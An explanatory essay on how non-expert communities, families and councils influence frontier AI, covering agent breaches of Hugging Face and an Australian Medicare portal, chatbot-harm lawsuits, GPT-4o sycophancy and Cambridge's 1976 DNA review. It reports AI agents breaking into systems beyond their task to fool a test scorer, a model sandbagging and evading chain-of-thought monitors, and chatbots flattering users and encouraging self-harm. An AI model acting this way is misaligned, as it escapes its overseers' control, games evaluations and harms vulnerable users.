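# How non-expert communities can influence powerful technologies they cannot inspect

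## What communities can see of frontier AI, and how they can act on it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, the developers, train and release these models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most people affected by the models have no technical training in AI. They include residents near a data centre, parents of teenagers who confide in a chatbot, town councillors, charity workers and the operators of small water utilities. Such people form a non-expert community when they share a place, an occupation or an experience of harm, and they may want a say in a technology they cannot examine.

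Communities faced this problem before AI. In 1976 a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether local laboratories should do genetic engineering experiments. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, faced a similar problem with radioactive fallout, as did a Swedish town with nuclear waste. Frontier AI adds a complication because most AI specialists cannot examine the leading models either.

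### Why outsiders cannot inspect a frontier model

Inspecting an AI model means directly examining its weights, its training data and its developer's internal tests. The weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. The training data are the text, images and other material from which the model learned. The internal tests are trials the developer runs before release, for instance to find out whether the model can break into a computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, disclose little about the training data, and largely decide which test results to publish. Some companies do release weights for anyone to download. Specialists can learn a good deal from these "open-weight" models, but a non-expert group such as a parish council could not interpret the numbers.

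Developers have all of this and still see only part of what their models are doing. One of their main checks on an agent is to read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that this check was less dependable than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Because of the trend, it still called for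 auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) described a related worry about the same model. According to press reports, Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language, which leaves people less to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the reporting had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. People without access to the model cannot settle that dispute.

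A right to see the files would therefore help a community less than it might seem. But a developer's assurance that a model is safe also deserves some caution, because the developer itself acknowledges gaps in the tests behind it.

### What outsiders can observe

Communities can still see a good deal of frontier AI. Anyone with an account can ask a model questions and keep the answers. Families, teachers and doctors see what happens to the people who use it. Data centres are often enormous, and they have planning applications, grid connections and water supplies. Companies file documents with courts and regulators, and their executives testify before legislatures.

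None of this evidence is perfect. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and its developer can alter it overnight. A change in someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may have other causes. Even physical facts can be hard to get. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that shield the energy and water figures of individual data centres from residents, journalists and researchers. Public documents also tend to arrive late, after somebody has asked for them.

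### Who notices first

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much can depend on who happens to be watching.

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into its systems, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of computers. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise, detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had produced them.

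OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an internal tool flagged unusual activity. The next day OpenAI found evidence that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment of recognition, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its investigation and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

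In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI discovered the breach and nobody in the government noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after a senator requested them. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon in a daily check, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days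 after the email.

In late September Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained of the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion, CNA reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

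Hugging Face noticed its intrusion and the Australian agency did not, probably more because the intrusions differed in size than because the victims differed in skill. The Australian agency has a security centre that operates around the clock. But the agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions and reached deep into its systems, whereas the Medicare agent, by OpenAI's account, read portions of some program files and settings, listed others and created one small test file. No one could have predicted either incident from the behaviour of a public chatbot, because the agents were running inside OpenAI without the safeguards of its released products. A library or a village clinic is far less well equipped than either victim, and would most likely learn of a quiet breach as Australia did, from an email, if the developer chose to send one.

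### Four routes to influence

People who cannot inspect a technology have four main ways to affect what happens with it.

Early noticing means seeing and reporting a technology's effects before its makers or regulators have recognised them. Cyclists do this when they list near misses at a new junction before any accidents appear in the official figures. Hugging Face did it in July, when it described an attack in detail. The case also shows a limit of early noticing, because identifying the attacker took information that only OpenAI had.

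Participation means taking part in a decision, whether by answering a consultation or by holding the deciding vote. Residents who vote at a town meeting on the sale of a playing field are participating. Their position is stronger when they have leverage, meaning something a developer needs that they can grant, withhold or attach conditions to, such as land, a permit or a legal approval.

Communities that cannot inspect AI themselves need trusted intermediaries who can, much as a house buyer who knows nothing about roofs hires a surveyor. The intermediary may be a research group, a regulator or a public official with legal access to documents. After the Hugging Face attack, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, read about 1,300 agent transcripts. They reported that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, and not to get the test answers,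 as was commonly believed. The agents could already produce answers. No lay group could have carried out this review. However, it took place at OpenAI's request and covered only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini notes, so the company under scrutiny may have influenced who conducted the review and what they examined.

Local capability is the skill, staff and equipment that let a community keep essential services running when a technology fails or an attacker turns it against them. A village shop with a cash box and a paper ledger can keep trading when the card machine is down. Hugging Face found that it needed a similar fallback during its own emergency. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder and blocked the requests. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines,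 and they advise others to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. A reader commenting on the notice asked whether victims with less hardware could do the same. Another replied that four small machines would be enough, but did not address who in a small organisation would know how to use them.

### How much power a participant holds

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to controlling a budget. The standard way to distinguish these forms comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, an American specialist in urban policy. She had seen federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods promise residents a voice, and she ranked what residents actually received on a ladder of eight rungs.

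Arnstein classed the two lowest rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation. On these rungs, officials use a committee or a meeting to win people's support or to cure them of their objections. She called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Here people receive information, give their opinions or get a few seats on a board, with no assurance that anybody will act on what they say. She counted only the top three rungs as citizen power: partnership, in which residents negotiate and share decisions; delegated power, in which they hold the dominant say; and citizen control, in which they run the programme themselves.

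A public comment period on a data centre is a form of consultation. A community benefit agreement, in which a company makes enforceable commitments on matters such as local jobs or environmental protection, is closer to partnership. IHRB recommends these agreements but warns that their value depends heavily on a community's capacity and bargaining power.

The ladder measures power over a particular decision. This matters for AI because a city council may be able to veto a building but have no say over the model that runs inside it.

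### What the public has to contribute

People who work on AI governance disagree about how much of this influence is worth having. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue that affected people know things that experts don't. A hospital's patients, for example, know things about their own lives and values that bear on how it should use AI, and those values vary by place. Verhulst and Chwalisz call their position AI localism. They also argue that people trust processes they can see and influence, and that a community is less likely to resist when it has given its informal consent, or "social licence". Finally, they claim that citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group studies a question at length, make decisions better informed and more legitimate.

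They argue against starting at the global level because no world authority can enforce what a global assembly decides. They also find it hard to point to any concrete effect of the global citizens' assembly on climate, which produced seven one-sentence statements. They cite 153 local initiatives in one database as evidence that another way exists, but the count does not show that the initiatives worked. Chwalisz also runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. The larger difficulty is that a town's authority stops at its boundary. It can decide how its schools and clinics use AI, but developers train frontier models somewhere else.

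People who think frontier safety needs technical institutions above all start from that gap, and they see the public's part as supplying political pressure. In their view, the Medicare breach calls for investigators who can read an agent's logs and laws that compel a developer to hand them over. A local assembly could not read the logs or compel their release, but voters can demand such investigators and laws. People also disagree about whether mass pressure helps. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the doubts of Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. In his view, demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium (a temporary ban) on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy and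 could push the risk of human extinction off the agenda.

Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape the result. Transformer largely agrees, arguing that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over a large company than researchers do. It cites a poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. If that is right, people campaigning on extinction have little popular support to lose and may need allies with other grievances.

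IHRB emphasises power. It says communities often report that companies consult them but rarely feel heard, and that companies gather information while keeping control of the decision. Such participation mainly serves whoever organises it. The commentary gives no figures for how often this happens, but it sensibly proposes testing whether the engagement changed the outcome. Verhulst and Chwalisz could accept that test, since they too want assemblies connected to real authority. They disagree with the advocates of technical institutions about whether the most important decisions concern how a hospital uses a model or whether a company should train and release it.

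### Five questions for every case

A panel on genetic engineering in 1976 and an attack on water utilities in 2026 have little in common on the surface. They become comparable if one asks the same things of each:

1. What could the community not see?
2. What could it observe?
3. What leverage did it have?
4. Who supplied the expertise?
5. What changed that would not have changed anyway?

The fifth question is easy to answer wrongly, because a campaign followed by a reform looks like a success whether or not it caused the reform. Hugging Face's disclosure came four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, but OpenAI's own alert of 19 July had already started an internal investigation, so the company might have identified them without help. The exchange with Hugging Face clearly did connect two inquiries that neither side had known were about the same event.

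The same question arises on a larger scale in Australia. CNA reported that on 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of the review that followed the breach, including mandatory reporting by AI companies, and announced a regulator with powers to evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill containing these measures in 2027. Information Age says the breach gave ministers "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests that they were already considering such a law. The reporting duty is the measure most likely to have resulted from the breach, since it addresses the exact failure that the Medicare case exposed. It is much harder to say whether the government would have proposed the regulator anyway.

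## Families who reported harm from chatbots

Services such as ChatGPT store each user's conversations, so a family with access to a relative's account can read months of messages without knowing how the model works. The logs contain the exact words of both the user and the chatbot, which is a better record than people usually have of an injury they blame on a product. Families cannot learn from the logs how the developer trained the model or what the developer's tests found.

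Two bereaved American families did the most to bring reports of harm from chatbots to public attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Matt and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they presented his conversations with ChatGPT and said the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

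*Real therapists cite dangers of AI counseling* (Furbay) traces a Senate hearing on chatbots to the Raines' discovery of their son's chat logs. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified there in September 2025. Their evidence reached the public early, but it came too late to help their own families. The Raines, who knew their son, read his messages only after he had died. OpenAI had stored the messages but knew nothing else about him. Since then, parents have asked most of all for a way to be warned in time.

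### A support group that supplied data

People who survived a crisis, or whose relatives did, organised separately. Etienne Brisson, a former business coach in Quebec, started the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while a relative was still in hospital after a breakdown, Patriquin writes in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that he was shocked to find no support and essentially no research.

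The group's members describe delusions that grew during long exchanges with a chatbot. Allan Brooks, the group's first employee, went through such an episode and is now suing OpenAI. He distinguishes three kinds of delusion: supposed discoveries in mathematics or science, spiritual beliefs, and feelings of persecution, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in every personal quarrel. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reported about 400 members, with about 20 people at each weekly meeting. The organisers vet newcomers because defenders of AI disrupted early sessions. They also put people in touch with lawyers and mental health professionals, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025).

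Brisson told Patriquin (2026, *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*) that the group had helped 357 people by March 2026. The accounts it has collected come from 22 countries and include 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News. These figures are based on reports to a support group, which do not establish what part a chatbot played in each case.

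The group probably helped most by contributing to research. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Brisson says his group referred 12 of them. With their consent, the group had identifying details removed before the researchers saw any logs.

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. The team defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used another AI model to look for them in every message. On a sample of 560 messages, this model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged in the two most sensitive categories, and rejected as false alarms 12 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 51 of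 the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 per cent of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became several times more likely to express it too and to claim that it was conscious. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56 per cent of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10 per cent of the time. They did worse when users spoke of violence towards others, although the paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, a third and 17 per cent.

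Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Moore suggested to Patriquin that chatbots had in effect learned that romantic talk keeps people in the conversation. The data also fit the opposite explanation, that people already attached to a chatbot both say romantic things and stay longer. The paper acknowledges both possibilities.

### What a court can compel

Chat logs don't show which tests the company ran before release, what its staff warned about, or how many similar conversations its systems flagged. Families who sue can get some of this information through discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. A judge can penalise a party that refuses. The families' lawyers, and the experts they hire, may then read internal emails and test results that no customer could get by asking.

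To get that far, the families need a legal theory that a judge will accept. They rely on old ones, including negligence, wrongful death and strict products liability, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test suits people without technical training because it depends more on reasonable expectations than on how the model works. Internal documents can still strengthen a case, for instance if they show that staff knew of a danger or had a safer design available.

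Lawyers can also use a developer's own publications to argue against it. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to come off her medication. Her parents' lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. It bans reproducing copyrighted text and doesn't let users override that ban, but it gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and could have set one here, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

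Discovery has serious limits as a form of inspection. It covers only material relevant to the claims. Judges often let companies keep documents confidential, so a family may see documents it cannot discuss. Companies can also use discovery to seek information from families. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company will seek only information relevant to each case, which implies that grieving relatives must expect requests for private material. A settlement ends the process, often before the public has seen much of the evidence.

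### Where the cases stand

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. A filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). JURIST reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit.

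According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately release the terms. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm announced that they would work together on young people's safety. Because the cases were settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a child's death.

The Raines' suit is still pending as part of a larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco ordered that cases against OpenAI from several California counties be coordinated, so that one court could handle their shared disputes over evidence and law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12. The Superior Court of California's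 *Order Re* (2026) lists both the Raines' suit and Brooks's.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs in these cases say that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, was a defective product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegations that the model reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordinating the cases should help families with few resources, because one set of demands for documents can serve them all, but it can also slow them down. Murphy's order put every case on hold until a trial judge took over, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers had opposed coordination.

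Cases elsewhere will test the legal theory. *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, from The Answer San Diego, reported that OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut in August 2025. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the suit claims ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If judges agree, families won't be able to rely on strict liability and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which depends far more on what they can learn from inside the company.

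### The flattery that users noticed

Developers can inspect their models, but users may still notice a problem first. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user wrote that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

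OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the updated model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

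The company had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests of behaviour had good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impression against the encouraging test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

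Users helped create the fault through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and exposed it through their complaints. A rating records only whether someone liked one reply, whereas in a written complaint a person can describe a pattern over many replies and object to the quality that makes each one pleasant. The company had collected a great many ratings but had given too little weight to such criticism, even when it came from its own staff.

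OpenAI was monitoring early use that weekend, so it might have withdrawn the update even without the outcry, though perhaps more slowly. Outsiders may have had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed than on the withdrawal. Willison (2025) called its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". About three days later, OpenAI published a second, which he welcomed as similar to a good engineering post-mortem. In it, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

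After the rollback, OpenAI kept GPT-4o itself in the consumer app until 13 February 2026. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 81 per cent of the conversations were with GPT-4o, although they could not identify the model nine participants had used. GPT-4o's popularity may explain that share. The researchers also found sycophancy in its successor, GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

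### What 0.15 per cent means

In October 2025 OpenAI gave the public a first idea of scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million. The calculation is short:

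800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

Even a rare failure matters at this scale. If ChatGPT responded badly to only one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people, it would fail 12,000 of them every week. (The one in a hundred is an illustration. OpenAI gives error rates for deliberately difficult tests and says that they do not represent ordinary use.)

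The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal. A service with 800 million users would have many suicidal people among them whatever it did, and some people open a chatbot because they are already in distress. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 per cent of American adults reported using chatbots for their mental health. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, a researcher would have to know how many of the 1.2 million would have been planning suicide without it. That would require comparing otherwise similar people who use it more and less, or randomly assigning people to different versions, and OpenAI's estimate involves neither.

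The count is uncertain. OpenAI warns that any system for detecting rare events produces false alarms. Suppose that 1,500 people in a group of one million express suicidal intent, and that a detector classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will find 1,485 of the 1,500, but it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Most of the people it flags will therefore not have expressed suicidal intent. OpenAI does not explain how far it corrected its estimate for false alarms. The count could also be too low, because some people hint at their intentions or never mention them.

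### Anecdotes without a denominator

Critics of the families' evidence point out that it cannot be used to calculate risk. The Human Line Project can count the people who come to it for help, but not the people who use chatbots just as heavily and are unharmed or benefit. A delusion about a chatbot also does not prove that the chatbot caused it. People have long worked new technology into their delusions, and Moore and colleagues mention a classic account from 1919 of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

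Moore and colleagues excluded any log without signs of delusion, so all 19 people in the study showed delusions because of how they were selected. Some had already appeared in prominent news stories, and journalists had referred some of them to the researchers. The Human Line Project also introduces people to lawyers, so a newspaper article, a lawsuit and an academic paper may all describe the same person.

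These criticisms are correct about how common the harm is, and mostly correct about its cause. They apply less to what a chat log records directly. If a chatbot on sale to the public encouraged self-harm after a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, a safeguard failed, and one authentic log is enough to show it. Similarly, a court only has to decide whether a product harmed a particular person, regardless of how many others used it safely.

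On questions of how often a harm occurs and what causes it, anecdotes are best defended as a way to help researchers decide what to measure. Medicines regulators use them this way. They accept reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients without requiring proof that the drug was responsible, look for clusters, and then turn to studies with comparison groups. Some clusters turn out to be coincidence, but regulators still consider the reports worth collecting.

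Something similar has begun with chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for its new models. Moore and colleagues summarise a study in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed. Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found "reality distortion" to be rare but concerning, according to Irish Tech News. That total makes it possible to calculate a rate, though per conversation rather than per person.

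It is harder to establish that chatbots caused the harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper that links extensive use with severe outcomes, including suicide. That link alone does not show whether heavy use caused the outcomes or whether people who were already troubled used chatbots more. Psychiatrists are also careful with the term "AI psychosis", which Hudon and Stip (2025) use only as a descriptive label, not as a proposed diagnosis. Experiments can settle some questions about cause. In at least one, a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, a chatbot reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. Meanwhile, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) reports that psychologists are pressing for safeguards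 for vulnerable users.

A drug regulator can demand data from the manufacturer, but chatbot developers hold the totals needed to work out how common harm is, and they choose what to count and what to publish. Their categories also involve judgement, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Families can prompt developers to measure harm, but they cannot check the results until companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, as Moore and colleagues propose.

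### What changed, and whose doing it was

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also announced that conversations showing acute distress would go to a model that reasons longer before answering. Moore and colleagues present the company's changes that summer as a response to press coverage of teenage suicides, including those of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. However, OpenAI had already written in May, after the flattery episode, that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a bigger part of its safety work. The families and the reporters who told their stories therefore probably influenced the timing of the changes and their attention to teenagers more than the decision to address distress.

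The families' influence looks stronger at Character.AI, which announced in late 2025 that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Companies are reluctant to give up a whole age group of customers, and Character.AI was facing lawsuits from several families, all concerning young people. Reporters and public officials were also pressing the company, and the settlements produced no public finding about which pressure mattered most.

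In the same period, California passed SB 243, a law on "companion" chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and regularly remind users known to be minors that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give outsiders a small part of the missing data. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months after Garcia filed her suit, and she campaigned for it. The link between a family and a reform is therefore easier to trace here than for the product changes, although legislators wrote the terms.

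Other officials followed in December 2025, when 42 state attorneys general wrote to developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", Moore and colleagues report. The phrase combines sycophancy, which users had identified in April, with the delusions that support groups and plaintiffs had described since. The letter was not binding, but several governments have since gone to court. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. British Columbia is suing over a mass shooting at a school and says OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The mother of one victim had brought her own case in British Columbia by March 2026. The tv3.lt article also describes a suit by California, but that suit concerns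 the attack on Hugging Face, so the families had little influence on it.

OpenAI continued to change ChatGPT during 2026. In February it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user seemed to need support. Later in the year it described work on recognising dangers that emerge only over many messages. Many of the reported delusions developed in long conversations, so this work addresses a weakness already visible in users' logs. OpenAI had also identified the weakness in its own tests, and it does not credit the families with the change.

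For some parents these measures are not enough. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April. They say that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, besides damages, they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe for them. A court that granted this would have to decide who verifies it and what OpenAI must show them.

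## City councils and a technology they did not understand: Cambridge in 1976 and New York in 2026

Parents who want an independent check on a chatbot have to ask a judge to order one. A city council can require one by local law if the activity happens inside the city and no higher level of government has ruled out such a requirement. But most councillors know no more about an advanced technology than their voters do, and the experts they consult may disagree. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced this problem in 1976, when Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were taking up genetic engineering. New York's council faced it in 2026 with frontier AI.

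### The dispute over Harvard's laboratory

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides. They use the technique to study what genes do and to develop treatments for disease.

The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. *One city's concern*, a February 1977 article in The Economist, described critics' fear that altered bacteria might leave a laboratory in its waste, or with a worker, and spread a new disease through the city. Biologists had also taken this possibility seriously, and in 1975 they agreed to build special laboratories for the work and to try to develop strains that could not live outside them.

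The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ranked experiments by the kind of laboratory they required, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a critical article by politically active scientists, a P3 laboratory had controlled access and low air pressure, which keeps air from flowing out. P4 added airlocks, showers for staff, and treatment of waste and air. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and its own scientists disagreed fiercely about the hazards.

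On 8 June 1976 the Boston Phoenix, a weekly newspaper, put the words "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up the story at once. He had long feuded with Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He called a public hearing for 23 June, the same day the NIH announced its safety guidelines. Residents packed City Hall, high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and professors and deans from Harvard and MIT testified.

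The council held a second hearing on 7 July and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Experiments that the NIH considered less dangerous continued. Science for the People objected to that exemption, arguing that the NIH had based its ranking on a subjective division between "lower" and "higher" organisms, not on measurements of risk. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, for and against, at both hearings.

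The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then, in January 1977, by another 30 days. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the last extension did not delay Harvard, because its new laboratories would not be ready until May or June. But MIT already had some P3 laboratories waiting. The city got about seven months to think, with fairly little disruption to the universities.

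### How the review board worked

In July the council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents who would study the hazards and advise the council. The members took up their posts in early August. Dalton counted eight members and Science for the People counted nine. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor, chaired the board, and the others included an engineer, a professor of urban planning, a doctor, a secretary and several community activists, according to The Economist. None was a research scientist, but the engineer, professor and doctor gave the panel more practice with technical arguments than most of the city had.

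The Harvard Crimson reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. The board also held a debate on the hazards on 23 November. Meanwhile, scientists were campaigning in public. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard professor who later shared a Nobel Prize, recalls that researchers set up counters in the street and took representatives of the city council into the laboratories. At a market in Kendall Square, one booth supported the research and another opposed it.

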